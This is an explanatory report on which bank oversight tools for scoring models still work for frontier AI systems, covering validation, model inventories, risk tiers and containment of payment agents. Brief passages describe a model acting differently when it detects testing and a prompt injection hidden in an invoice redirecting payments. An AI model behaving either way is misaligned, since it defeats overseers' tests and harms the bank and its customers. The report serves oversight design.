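# Which oversight tools built for simple scoring models still work for frontier AI systems

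## Scoring models, frontier systems and the oversight tools in question

A scoring model is a formula or table that turns a fixed list of facts about a case into one number, such as the probability that a borrower will default or that a policyholder will die within the year. Banks, insurers and employers have relied on such models for decades. In that time, regulators, auditors and the firms themselves have developed ways to oversee them. They test a model before using it, document how it works, monitor it afterwards, and measure whether it excludes some groups of people more than others.

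Many of the same firms now also use frontier systems, products built on the most capable general-purpose AI models. These systems write text, run software and take actions. Each older tool was designed with assumptions about the system it inspects, and whether it works on frontier systems depends on those assumptions. Scoring models met them so easily that people seldom had reason to state them.

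### How a scoring model works

The actuarial table is the oldest kind of scoring model. For each age, an insurer calculates the share of people alive at the start of a year who died before its end. If 500 of 50,000 insured sixty-year-olds died, the entry for age sixty is 0.01. To price a one-year, $100,000 policy for a sixty-year-old, the insurer looks up that entry and calculates expected claims of about $1,000.

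A credit scorecard adds or deducts points for each of several facts about an applicant, and the lender compares the total with a cut-off. Lenders had scorecards before 1950, according to *Credit Scoring Models* (1997), a guide for bank examiners by the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks.

The points often come from logistic regression, a statistical method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no event. If p is the probability of default, the odds are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Logistic regression treats the log-odds as a weighted sum of the facts, because a sum can take any value while a probability has to stay between 0 and 1. It then picks the weights that make the defaults and repayments in the lender's past records most probable. An invented scorecard with three facts might look like this:

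log-odds of default = −3.0 + 1.2 × (missed payment, 0 or 1) + 2.0 × (share of card limit used) − 0.1 × (years of credit history)

For an applicant with a missed payment, 0.8 of the limit used and 4 years of history, the log-odds of default are −3.0 + 1.2 + 1.6 − 0.4 = −0.6. The lender converts this to a probability by computing 1/(1 + e^0.6), which gives a 35% chance of default.

Anyone can read the weights. A missed payment multiplies the odds of default by e^1.2, or about 3.3, for every applicant. Without the missed payment, the same applicant would have log-odds of −1.8 and a 14% chance of default. A lender that prefers points can multiply the log-odds by −10 and add 200. A missed payment then lowers the score by 12 points, each year of history adds one, and this applicant scores 206. If the cut-off is 210, the lender rejects the application.

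Such a model can be right in two ways. Rank-ordering is how well its scores separate cases that turn out badly from those that turn out well, and calibration is how closely its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. Suppose a recession doubles everyone's odds of default. This is equivalent to changing the −3.0 in the formula to −2.3, and it raises the applicant's true chance of default from 35% to 52%. The rank-ordering of applicants stays the same, but the old probabilities are now too low. The OCC gave a similar example, in which the number of good accounts for every bad one at a score of 200 fell from 60 to 30. By the convention it described, that model still counted as a valid predictor of risk, although the share of bad accounts had roughly doubled.

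### Where the oversight tools came from

Some of the earliest oversight tools came from discrimination law. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Company* (1971), the US Supreme Court considered an employer that required a high-school diploma or passing test scores for jobs in its best-paid departments. White employees were almost ten times as likely as Black employees to qualify, according to Mondaq's *EEOC to Close Investigations of Disparate Impact Discrimination*. The case established the idea of disparate impact, in which a neutral practice disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification, whatever the intent.

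Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974. Regulation B, the rule that implements it, contains an early legal standard for scoring models. In the wording of the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 202.2 Definitions* (2022), a credit scoring system evaluates creditworthiness "mechanically, based on key attributes of the applicant". To call its system "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound", a lender has to meet four conditions:

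- It bases the system on a comparison of creditworthy and non-creditworthy people who applied within a reasonable preceding period.
- It develops the system to evaluate creditworthiness in the service of its legitimate business interests.
- It develops and validates the system by accepted statistical methods.
- It revalidates the system periodically and adjusts it to keep its predictive power.

Every other way of judging applicants counts as "judgmental".

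BankersOnline's *Credit Scoring Systems Under Reg B* points out that Regulation B's definition of a sound scoring system serves only to settle how a system may consider an applicant's age. A lender could lawfully use a system that failed the definition's four conditions. But only a sound system could score age as a predictive variable, and then only if applicants aged 62 or older did no worse on that factor than younger ones.

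Employment law followed a similar course. In August 1978, four federal agencies adopted the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*: the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the Civil Service Commission, the Department of Labor and the Department of Justice. The guidelines gave employers a method for showing that a hiring test is related to the job even though it disadvantages some group.

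By the 1990s scoring had spread through retail lending, and the 1997 guidance responded to problems that OCC examiners had already seen. Some banks had staff who could not monitor a model, or records too poor to validate one. Some applied models to products and regions the models weren't built for, and some overrode the scores so often that they had little effect.

The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known to bankers as SR 11-7, extended the discipline from credit scoring to every kind of quantitative model in a bank. Earlier guidance focused on validation, but SR 11-7 also covered how banks develop models, who uses them, and who has the authority to restrict them.

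Much of this legal basis changed in 2026. On 17 April the bank regulators replaced SR 11-7 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, which excludes generative and agentic AI. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) rescinded the 1997 guidance the same day. A Consumer Financial Protection Bureau rule, in force since 21 July, removed disparate impact from Regulation B, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*.

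The EEOC also put the 1978 guidelines on its list for rescission. But The National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) notes that disparate-impact liability in employment is written into the statute and survives, and that a growing number of states and cities are adding their own requirements, including bias audits of automated hiring tools. The methods therefore still have users, even where the federal texts behind them are gone.

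### The tools themselves

Model risk management is a bank's practice of listing, testing, documenting and limiting the models it relies on. Its core is validation, which means checking whether a model works as intended and what its limits are. SR 11-7 divided validation into three parts. The 2026 text keeps all three, though Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) notes that the new text covers each far more briefly.

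- Conceptual soundness asks whether a model's design, data and assumptions give good reason to expect it to work: why years of credit history should count at all, for instance, or whether the past borrowers resemble today's applicants.
- Outcomes analysis compares the model's outputs with what later happened, so that a lender learns whether about 35 in every 100 applicants with a predicted risk of 35% went on to default.
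- Ongoing monitoring repeats checks after approval, to make sure that neither the model nor the population it scores has changed.

To support validation, the bank keeps an inventory of its models and documents each one, including its assumptions and known weaknesses. It also arranges effective challenge, which is critical review by people with the competence, independence and standing to get a model changed.

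Other tools protect the person being scored. When a lender refuses an applicant, it gives them reason codes, which are factors that lowered their score. For the applicant above, heavy use of the card limit (1.6) and the missed payment (1.2) added most to the log-odds, so the lender should report those two.

To look for disparate impact, an auditor starts with the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. If a lender approves 60% of one group and 42% of another, the second group's ratio is 0.7. Under the four-fifths rule for hiring, enforcement agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024).

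A practice with a low ratio may still be justified. The OCC accepted a variable in a scorecard if it had a statistical relation to loan performance and an understandable relation to the applicant's creditworthiness. It also asked whether a comparably predictive variable would have a less discriminatory result. The same idea underlies the less discriminatory alternative, which is another model that serves the same purpose about as well with a smaller disparity. In a correspondence test, an outside experimenter submits matched cases that differ only in a signal of group membership, such as a name, and compares the responses.

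### What a frontier system is

A frontier system begins with a general-purpose model. Its developer trains a neural network, in effect a formula with billions of adjustable weights, on a vast body of text. The network learns to predict the next fragment of text, usually a word or part of one, from everything before it. It assigns a probability to every fragment in its vocabulary, and training adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the fragment that actually came next.

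The last step of that calculation is a logistic regression, extended from two possible outcomes to many thousands. Its inputs are thousands of intermediate quantities that emerged from training and that nobody named, whereas a person chose the three facts in the scorecard.

The developer then trains the model further on sample conversations, ratings of its answers, and tasks with checkable results, such as programs that have to pass a set of tests. A firm that builds a product on the model adds written instructions that precede each user's request. It also connects tools, such as web search, a programming environment or the firm's own databases, and adds safeguards, such as a filter that blocks certain requests. The model and these additions together make up the frontier system. A frontier system that takes actions through its tools over many steps, rather than only producing text or a score,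 is an agent.

As of late 2026, the best frontier systems write and repair large programs, often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and prove mathematical theorems that had been open for years. A bank could give one an applicant's account statements, tax return and letter explaining a missed payment, and get a reasoned recommendation within minutes. The recommendation might well be better than the scorecard's, but no one could look up how much weight the missed payment had carried.

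### Seven properties that the tools rely on

The oversight tools in question rely on several properties of scoring models. A scoring model has fixed inputs, one numerical output, one defined target, known training data, a stable version and a stated use, and it does not react to being tested.

Tools for looking inside a model depend most on fixed inputs. The Federal Reserve and OCC recommended sensitivity analysis, in which a reviewer changes an input slightly and checks that the output changes by a sensible amount. They also recommended trying extreme values to find where the model stops working. An analyst can cover the whole range of three inputs in an afternoon. Reason codes and the OCC's test of whether each variable is justified also need a short, fixed list of inputs.

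Outcomes analysis compares a number with an event, so it needs both of the next two properties. Lenders built a separate model for each kind of event. The 1997 guidance names application, behavioral, collection, profitability, fraud detection and bankruptcy models. To build an application model, a bank first defined what it counted as a good or a bad account.

A reviewer who knows what data a model was trained on can judge whether past cases are a fair guide to new ones. Regulation B called for scoring models to be built on applicants from a reasonably recent period, and the OCC wanted banks to show that the people in the development data resembled their current customers. A bank that bought a generic scorecard, built on other lenders' customers, had to check this resemblance with particular care.

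A validation report also describes one version of a model, used for one purpose. SR 11-7 therefore called for controls that let only approved people change a model's code and that record every change. It also called for validating material changes and for beginning development with a clear statement of purpose. The OCC warned, for example, that a bank may be acting unsafely if it uses a model built for business loans under $250,000 to score applicants for $1 million loans, even if the model works well for the smaller loans.

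The seventh property, that the model behaves the same whether or not it is being examined, is easy to overlook because every scorecard has it. The formula gives −0.6 for the applicant above whether a loan officer or an auditor enters the figures. People do react to scoring, which can change the population while the formula stays the same. The OCC described card offers that many more of the weaker borrowers within the approved range accepted than expected, and fewer of the stronger ones, so losses far exceeded the projection even though borrowers at each score behaved much as predicted. A frontier model may itself behave differently under examination if it can tell that it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness.

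Gradient-boosted trees, now common in lending, fall between the scorecard and the frontier system in complexity. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about a case that ends in a number. Boosting builds hundreds of small trees one after another, fitting each to the errors left by the earlier ones, and adds their numbers to get the log-odds.

| Property | Worked scorecard | Gradient-boosted trees | Frontier system |
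|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed inputs | Three facts, one weight each | A fixed list, often long, with no single weight per fact | Whatever text, images or files arrive |
| One numerical output | Log-odds of default | Log-odds of default | Text, code or actions |
| One defined target | Default | Default | None; training pursues many goals |
| Known training data | The lender's past loans | The lender's past loans | Vast, and largely undisclosed to outsiders |
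| Stable version | Until the lender changes it | Until the lender refits it, which may be often | Model, instructions and tools can each change separately |
| Stated use | Card applications | Card applications | Open-ended |
| No reaction to being tested | Holds | Holds | May fail |

Tree-based models keep most of the properties of simple scoring models. They have a fixed list of inputs, but the effect of each input is no longer fixed. For example, a missed payment might add 1.5 to the log-odds of someone with a short credit history and 0.2 to those of someone with a long one. This makes a refusal harder to explain. Frequent refitting also makes the model version less stable. The other five properties hold. This helps to explain why SR 26-2 can keep non-generative, non-agentic AI models in scope while suggesting that measures of interpretability, or comparison with other models, may suit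 some of them better than a review of their theory.

A firm can make several of the old tools usable again for a frontier system by restricting how it uses the system. It could supply the same three facts every time, ask only for a probability of default, stay on one version of the model where the developer allows that, and forbid every other use. This is a sensible way to deploy such a system, though it gives up most of what made the system worth buying. The firm would still lack the training data and be unable to rule out evaluation awareness. It would also need to compare the system's estimates with real defaults before trusting them as much as a scorecard's, because a scorecard calculates its 35% from weights fitted to records of default, while a chat system generates "35%" as text.

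### What it means for a tool to survive

An oversight tool built for scoring models still works for frontier systems if someone can still use it and its result still supports the conclusion people used to draw from it.

Failure on the first test is easy to notice, because a reviewer who asks for the weight on a missed payment gets no answer. Failure on the second is harder to notice, because the procedure still runs and produces a figure for the file. For example, the bank with the $1 million loans could compute a score for every applicant, but the score no longer supported a lending decision. SR 11-7 gives a related warning about benchmarking, the comparison of one model with another. It counts close agreement in a model's favor but cautions banks not to draw false comfort from it.

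Applying the second test starts with naming the conclusion. For example, when a lender finds that 35 of every 100 applicants with a predicted risk of 35% defaulted, it concludes that similar applicants next year will default at about that rate, and it sets its prices accordingly. A tool that passes both tests carries over to frontier systems. A tool that fails either test needs rebuilding if another procedure can serve the same purpose; otherwise, it fails outright.

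Whether a tool still works does not depend on whether the law requires it. A regulator can require a check that is no longer informative, and a sound measurement remains sound after the rule requiring it is repealed.

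## What counts as a model: definitions, inventories and risk tiers

Before a bank validates or monitors a system as a model, it has to decide whether the system counts as one. If it does, the bank adds it to an inventory and assigns it a risk tier, which determines how much checking it gets. A system that the bank doesn't count as a model may get none of these checks, however much damage it could do.

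### Two definitions

Under SR 11-7, a model was any quantitative method that turned input data into numerical estimates by applying theories and assumptions from statistics, economics, finance or mathematics. The inputs could be judgments, such as a loan officer's opinion of a company's managers, as long as the output was a quantity.

The Federal Reserve and the other bank regulators narrowed this definition in SR 26-2. A model now has to be a "complex" method, a word they do not define, and it has to apply statistical, economic or financial theories. The definition no longer lists mathematical theories. They also exclude simple arithmetic, such as spreadsheet calculations, and deterministic rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it.

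The scorecard with three facts is a model under both definitions, though the word "complex" makes this less obvious under the second. A loan officer using it only adds up points, but the points came from logistic regression, and the regulators state that their principles apply to traditional statistical models.

Spreadsheets are harder to classify because they can hold almost anything. Suppose a bank estimates next year's credit card losses by multiplying $400 million of balances by an assumed loss rate of 2%, which gives $8 million. The bank could well have listed this calculation as a model under SR 11-7, since it turns an assumption into a quantitative estimate, but under SR 26-2 it looks like simple arithmetic. If the actual loss rate is 3%, the bank will have underestimated its losses by $4 million under either definition.

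A chatbot that drafts credit memos, which set out bank staff's case for a loan, produces prose rather than a numerical estimate, so a strict reader of SR 11-7 would not have counted it as a model. A looser reader could have counted it because the underlying network calculates a probability for every fragment of text, though these probabilities don't estimate anything the bank wants to know. The regulators settled the question in a footnote to SR 26-2 that calls generative and agentic AI models "novel and rapidly evolving" and excludes them from the guidance.

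An agent that makes payments fits the older definition even less well, because its main output is an action. Two months before SR 26-2 appeared, Krishan Sharma, who leads model risk work at Citigroup, suggested in *SR 11-7 in the Age of Agentic AI* (2026) that the 2011 definition may be too narrow for systems that initiate actions. Replacing the AI with ordinary software would not bring the payments into scope either, because SR 26-2 excludes rule-based software like a program that pays every invoice matching a purchase order.

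| System | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Scorecard | In | In |
| Spreadsheet applying an assumed loss rate | Probably in | Probably out, as simple arithmetic |
| Chatbot that drafts credit memos | Doubtful, since the output is text | Out, as generative AI |
| AI agent that makes payments | Doubtful, since the output is an action | Out, as agentic AI |
| Rule-based program that makes payments | Probably out | Out, as rule-based software |

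The footnote defines the guidance's scope by technology, regardless of use. A bank could ask a frontier system for an applicant's probability of default and use the answer to set the interest rate. That estimate would serve the same purpose as a scorecard's, but the guidance would cover only the scorecard, whose errors are easier to find.

Some designs combine a component that is in scope with one that is not. For example, a frontier system might read applicants' letters and record whether each one mentions a lost job, and a logistic regression might then use that record in a score. Only the regression is in scope, but a validator still has good reason to examine both, because the regulators count the quality of a model's inputs as part of its risk.

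The US bank regulators could have drawn the line differently, as other regulators have. In its 2023 statement SS1/23, the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority allowed a model's output to be qualitative, which could include a drafted memo. Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions included AI and machine learning in its definition of a model in Guideline E-23, published in final form in September 2025. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which brings together US state insurance regulators, adopted a template bulletin in December 2023 that asks insurers for a written program covering their AI systems, including those that generate content.

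### The reach and legal force of SR 26-2

The regulators expect SR 26-2 to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in total assets, but say it may also matter to smaller banks that rely on many complex models or do business outside traditional community banking. They also withdrew a separate 2021 statement on models used to detect money laundering, without replacing it. Orrick notes that these models now fall under the general guidance if they meet the new definition. A statistical model of unusual transactions could qualify, while a rule that flags every cash deposit above a fixed amount probably would not.

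Even the largest banks do not have to follow the guidance. It sets no enforceable standards, and the regulators write that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". Examiners who find a serious deficiency usually issue a "matter requiring attention", according to the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Developments*. This confidential written finding directs the bank to fix the problem. If the deficiency is bad enough, supervisors can also lower the bank's rating or begin an enforcement action. Under SR 26-2, departing from the guidance is not by itself a ground for any of these actions.

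Under a footnote, supervisors may still act on violations of law, or on unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. In August 2026, two of the three agencies adopted a uniform definition of "unsafe or unsound practice" for their enforcement actions (OCC, *Agencies Issue Final Rule to Prioritize Material Financial Risks*, 2026). The Federal Reserve's *Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (2026) tells examiners to put material financial risks first and avoid excessive attention to processes and documentation that pose no material risk to a bank's safety and soundness.

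This makes it harder for examiners to insist on a good inventory. To press a bank about a missing entry, an examiner must now connect the gap to a material risk, but the evidence for that connection might have been in the missing entry. According to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*, the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has urged regulators to scrap the policies that set a higher threshold for supervisory criticism, warning that they could obstruct the oversight needed to keep up with AI-enabled risks.

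Banks are still responsible for managing generative and agentic AI. The guidance's footnote on these systems says that a bank's own risk management and governance practices should guide its controls for any tool the guidance doesn't cover. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, likewise argues that banks still have to deal with the risks. According to the OCC's *Bulletin 2026-13* (2026), the regulators also planned a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. A request for information collects views without imposing duties on banks.

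### The inventory and the risk tier

SR 11-7 listed what a full entry in a bank's model inventory contains: the model's purpose, inputs and outputs, restrictions on its use, the people responsible for it, and the dates of past and planned validation. SR 26-2 is less specific. It describes the inventory as common industry practice and calls for enough information in it for the bank to understand its model risks, individually and together.

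The inventory entry lets a bank answer simple questions quickly. For example, if a credit bureau discovers that it misreported missed payments for six months, the bank can search for every model that uses missed-payment data and call the person in charge of each.

A risk tier is a rank that determines how much scrutiny a model gets. SR 26-2 doesn't prescribe specific tiers, but it describes what should go into a ranking. Inherent risk comes from the model itself, including its complexity, its assumptions and the quality of its data. Exposure is how much business depends on the output, which a bank can measure by the size of a loan portfolio. Purpose is what the bank uses the model for, and models that help meet regulatory requirements generally carry more risk. Exposure and purpose together determine a model's materiality.

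Suppose a bank sorts its models into three risk tiers. A scorecard used to decide on $2 billion of card lending would probably go in the top tier, with independent validation before use and a thorough review every year. If the bank used the same formula only to choose which customers receive a leaflet about budgeting, it could go in the bottom tier. For a model that a bank deems immaterial, SR 26-2 says it may be enough to identify the model, monitor its performance, and watch for conditions that would make it material.

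The weights are identical in both cases, so the tiers differ only because the model is used differently. Even so, banks could organize their inventories by model, because most scoring models had one main use.

### One model, hundreds of uses

A bank that buys access to a general-purpose model may use it to draft credit memos, summarize complaints, write software, answer customers and pay invoices. An inventory entry giving only the model's name, developer and version would be accurate but nearly useless. The bank couldn't assign the model a sensible risk tier, because the scrutiny that suits meeting notes is far too light for payments. It also couldn't record one validation result, because no single test covers all these jobs.

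The bank therefore needs to list each use and the instructions, tools and permissions that turn the general model into a particular system. The OCC's November 2026 framework for bank examiners takes a similar approach. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank may document what a system is and is not designed to do, who or what may invoke it, which data and systems it may access, what actions it could take, and when a person has to review or suspend it. The inventory may then link these limits to an owner and monitoring arrangements.

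Two invented entries show what such a list could contain:

| Field | Credit-memo chatbot | Payments agent |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Draft memos for loan officers | Pay suppliers' invoices |
| Outside its purpose | Recommending approval or refusal | Adding suppliers or changing their details |
| General-purpose model | Model A, version 3 | Model A, version 3 |
| Instructions | Version 12 | Version 5 |
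| Tools | Read the applicant's file | Read the invoice mailbox, send payments |
| Limits | Cannot change any record | $10,000 per payment, $50,000 per day |
| Human role | Loan officer edits and signs each memo | Supervisor approves payments over $2,000 |
| Owner | Head of business lending | Head of accounts payable |

Both entries name the same version of the same model. If its developer withdraws that version, or a researcher finds a way to make it ignore instructions, the bank can search for "Model A, version 3" and find every affected system. SR 26-2 already calls for banks to consider aggregate risk, which includes reliance on common data, assumptions or methods, and a shared general-purpose model is a particularly strong case of that reliance.

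An entry also has to show how the bank enforces each limit. The bank could write "never pay more than $10,000" in the agent's instructions, which the model may misread or fail to follow, or it could have the payment software reject any larger amount, whatever the model does. If the inventory records both as "limit: $10,000", a reviewer could mistake an instruction for a limit that the software enforces.

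Tools can be riskier in combination than separately. A tool that only reads email can't move money, and a payment tool that accepts instructions only from employees is easy to supervise. But an agent with both can receive an email from a stranger and then send money. An attacker might hide text in an invoice telling the agent to pay a different account, a technique called prompt injection. Morrison Foerster notes that a bank may treat the breadth of an agent's permissions and tools as part of its attack surface, the ways an attacker could get in. A reviewer therefore needs to see the whole set of tools when assigning a tier.

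Listing uses is harder than listing models because someone has to decide where one use ends and another begins. If every type of question an employee might ask gets its own entry, the bank will have thousands of entries and nobody will keep them current. But a single entry for "office assistant" could hide uses with very different risks. A workable rule is to start a new entry when a change in purpose, data, tools or permissions could change the system's risk tier or the tests it needs. Drafting emails and summarizing public reports could then share an entry, but connecting the assistant to customer accounts would require another.

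A tool's use can also change when its software doesn't. A loan officer using the memo chatbot may ask whether it would approve the loan, which turns a drafting tool into an adviser on credit decisions. Other tools never enter the inventory. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* asks whether institutions can produce an auditable inventory that includes browser extensions, personal accounts on work devices and consumer tools outside the corporate network. Scorecards rarely raised this problem because employees couldn't sign up for one on their own. For frontier systems, a bank has to compare its inventory with network records, invoices and samples of employees' prompts.

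### Ranking by consequence

The OCC published the framework for examiners, *Super Intelligence* (2026), on 4 November 2026. It took the term "Super Intelligence", or SI, from an executive order and uses it for the technologies that earlier texts called artificial intelligence, together with their "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". An ordinary customer-service chatbot therefore counts as SI. The title is misleading because superintelligence usually means AI that far exceeds human abilities.

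According to a footnote, the framework is mostly relevant to the generative and agentic systems that SR 26-2 leaves out. Its sixteen components cover areas such as permitted use, human control, data, vendors, testing and audit. It also gives an example method for assigning tiers.

The OCC suggests that banks classify each use of a system by its potential consequences, the transfer of agency (how far the bank hands a decision or action over to the system) and the degree of human oversight, rather than by technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based agent with authority to initiate transactions could present more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts.

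This example covers rule-based payment software, which both definitions of a model tend to miss because it has no statistical theory behind it, even though it can empty an account. The OCC's approach also avoids a problem with ranking by complexity. Any frontier system is far more complex than a scorecard, so a bank that gave complexity much weight would put every use of a frontier system in the top tier, including summarizing meeting notes. Its reviewers would then have less time for the payments agent.

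Morrison Foerster lists further factors a bank could consider, including whether an action is reversible, how sensitive the data are, what permissions the system has and which other systems depend on it. Examiners are to adjust their work to the materiality of each use. Campbell (2026) reports in *Bowman* that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, had argued in July for lighter regulation of low-risk uses of AI.

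Human oversight is the least reliable of the OCC's factors because its value depends on how people carry it out. The framework distinguishes a human in the loop, who reviews and approves an output or action before it takes effect, from a human on the loop, who watches and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. An employee who approves 400 payments in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, which may be enough to compare an amount with an invoice but not to investigate a suspicious supplier.

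If a bank lowers the agent's tier because of that employee, the agent gets less testing while the bank relies on a weak check. It is safer to assign the tier as if no employee reviewed the agent's work, and then to count human approval as a control that needs its own evidence. For example, the bank could slip known bad invoices into the queue and measure how many the employee catches.

According to Morrison Foerster's summary, the OCC says some principles of model risk management "may be instructive" for generative and agentic AI. A bank may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of its checks based on factors such as how fast the system changes, whether it gives different answers to the same input, and how much it relies on outside models that the developer updates continuously. Under the framework, banks have to work out which test supports which conclusion.

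Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the framework sets no expectations for banks and that the OCC does not expect them to assess themselves against it. The OCC also tells examiners not to treat SI as a separate category of risk. Banks still have a reason to prepare, because they can use the framework to see what examiners may ask.

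Seven weeks earlier, state regulators' umbrella group had published questions, documents and risk tiers for examiners to use when they inspect a bank's AI (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks. Most US banks are far below the $30 billion threshold in SR 26-2, so the state playbook can apply to many banks that the federal guidance largely leaves to their own practices.

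### Whether to extend the old guidance

Federal regulators say they left out generative and agentic AI because the technology is new and changing quickly. This is a good argument against detailed requirements. A rule written for the chatbots of 2023 would barely have addressed agents that spend a day rewriting a bank's software. Extending SR 11-7, the 2011 guidance, unchanged was also risky. The law firm Davis Polk reports that bankers widely saw it as too prescriptive yet unclear in important places. Banks might have produced many validation reports that looked thorough but established very little.

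The argument for excluding frontier systems is weaker when the guidance only sets out general principles. SR 26-2 is a short statement of principles with no enforceable standards, so including these systems would have committed the regulators to little. They could have said that a bank should know what systems it has, rank them by consequence and get independent criticism of the important ones. None of this depends on how the technology develops. Seven months later, the OCC again described generative and agentic AI as novel and rapidly evolving, but this time it gave that as a reason to publish a document and update it regularly.

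Sharma preferred refining SR 11-7 to abandoning it, which he warned could leave a regulatory vacuum. He considered its principles of governance, independent validation and effective challenge sound, but wanted more continuous checks, attention to the small number of AI vendors that many banks share, and clearer standards for how much explanation is enough. He described agents as systems that continuously learn and adapt, but developers commonly fix a model's weights before releasing it. His conclusion that behavior may change substantially between scheduled reviews still holds for many systems with fixed weights, because the developer can release a new version and the bank can change the instructions or add a tool.

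His proposal also assumes that the old principles come with usable methods. This is true of the inventory once each entry is a use, and of tiering once consequence counts for more than complexity. It is much less certain for validation. Even if everyone agrees that a bank should validate a payments agent, there may be no test that can show the agent will behave properly next month, especially if evaluation awareness affects the test.

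Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, argues that examiners already have some of the tools they need to make sure AI systems operate safely. Harker was president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia from 2015 to 2025 (American Banker, *Patrick T. Harker*). The OCC's framework partly supports his view because most of its components are familiar areas of bank supervision, such as vendor risk, cybersecurity and internal audit. For example, examiners can, without a new theory of AI, ask who is able to raise an agent's payment limit.

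A template can direct an examiner to the right question, but it doesn't show whether the answer is good. If a bank reports that its agent handled 10,000 test invoices correctly, the examiner has to know whether the tests included invoices designed to trick the agent, and whether the bank has changed the agent since. Examiners also need the authority to act on a poor answer, and the recent limits on supervisory criticism have made it harder for them to do so.

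State attorneys general have asked Congress to take the opposite approach from federal banking regulators, who excluded agentic AI from their guidance in 2026, according to *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026).

### Harm that capital cannot absorb

The most detailed attempt to adapt bank methods to agents comes from Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. The two authors work at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland and the Federal Reserve Board and write in their own names. They begin with the standard formula for expected loss on a loan:

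expected loss = probability of default × loss given default × exposure at default

If a borrower has a 2% chance of default, the bank would lose 40% of what is owed, and the loan is for $100,000, the expected loss is $800. Nagaraj and Lee replace each term with a counterpart for an agent:

expected harm = probability of a harmful action × severity of the harm × blast radius

The blast radius is how far the harm can reach. Suppose a payments agent has access to $2 million and a 0.1% chance each day of sending all of it to a thief, and the bank typically recovers half. The expected harm is $1,000 a day. A daily limit of $50,000, enforced by the payment software, reduces that to $25 without making the agent any more trustworthy.

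Their adaptation keeps several parts of model risk management and replaces others:

| In a bank | For an agent |
|---|---|
| Probability of default | Probability of a harmful action |
| Loss given default | Severity of the harm |
| Exposure at default | Blast radius |
| Inventory and tiering | Kept |
| Validation and effective challenge | Kept |
| Ongoing monitoring | Kept |
| Statement of risk appetite | The set of outcomes that the bank accepts |
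| Capital | No counterpart; the bank decides how much containment it needs |

Capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs a bank's losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything. Regulators can express the risk of a loan book as an amount of capital because both losses and capital are measured in dollars. In the usual mathematics of risk, adding a dollar of capital reduces the remaining requirement by exactly a dollar. Safeguards on an agent don't add up this way. A second approver who looks at the same screen as the first may catch little that the first missed. Nagaraj and Lee's measure of risk therefore gives a set of acceptable combinations of safeguards rather than a sum of money.

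They then prove a stronger result about irreversible harm. Only prevention can bring the risk of such harm within an acceptable limit, for example by never giving the agent the permission needed to cause it. No amount of detection, or of capacity to reverse actions, is enough. The proof assumes that review cannot intercept the irreversible action.

Much of the conclusion is already in that assumption, because checks after a decision cannot help if nothing can stop the action once the agent decides on it. Whether the assumption holds depends on how the bank builds the system. If the bank holds every large payment for an hour, staff have time to review and cancel it, but they have no such interval when an agent emails customer records to a stranger. The theorem is most useful for reviewing the inventory. For each permission, the bank should check whether anyone can stop or undo the action before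 it does harm. If no one can, the bank should remove the permission or add a delay before the action takes effect.

The claim that capital has no counterpart also needs some qualification. A bank's capital can absorb a stolen $50,000 like any other financial loss. When the harm falls on someone else, as with leaked medical bills or a family's missed house purchase, capital keeps the bank solvent but doesn't undo the harm. This was also true of scoring models, since the lender's capital never helped a wrongly rejected applicant. But an agent with broad permissions can do many more kinds of damage, so protecting the bank falls further short of protecting other people.

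Nagaraj and Lee's argument about shared models is stronger. If 100 systems each have a 1% chance of a serious failure this year, and the failures are independent, the chance that ten or more fail is less than one in ten million. If all 100 run on the same general-purpose model and fail only when it does, there is a 1% chance that they all fail together. The expected number of failures is one in both cases, so a bank that looks only at the average will not see the difference. Adding more systems on the same model does not reduce the chance that they all fail.

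Real systems fall somewhere between these extremes, since different instructions, tools and limits will keep some faults from spreading. Nagaraj and Lee describe their numbers as illustrative and leave calibrating them to real deployments as an open problem. They recommend limiting shared dependence on any single general-purpose model before something goes wrong. A bank can measure its own dependence by counting how many important uses in its inventory name the same model. It cannot see how many other banks rely on that model, so a supervisor would have to collect the inventories and compare them.

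## Reviewing a model's design and explaining its decisions

Once a bank has listed a system and ranked its risk, a validator examines how it works. People use the word "explain" to mean two things at this stage. A validator reviewing conceptual soundness wants to know whether the design gives good reason to expect the model to work, while a refused applicant wants the true reason for the refusal.

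A model can do well on design review and badly on explanation, or the reverse. A lender that deducted 20 points from every Capricorn could truthfully tell each of them that their star sign had lowered their score, though the design would be absurd. Another lender could have strong evidence that its model predicts default and still be unable to tell an applicant why it refused them.

### Reading a regression

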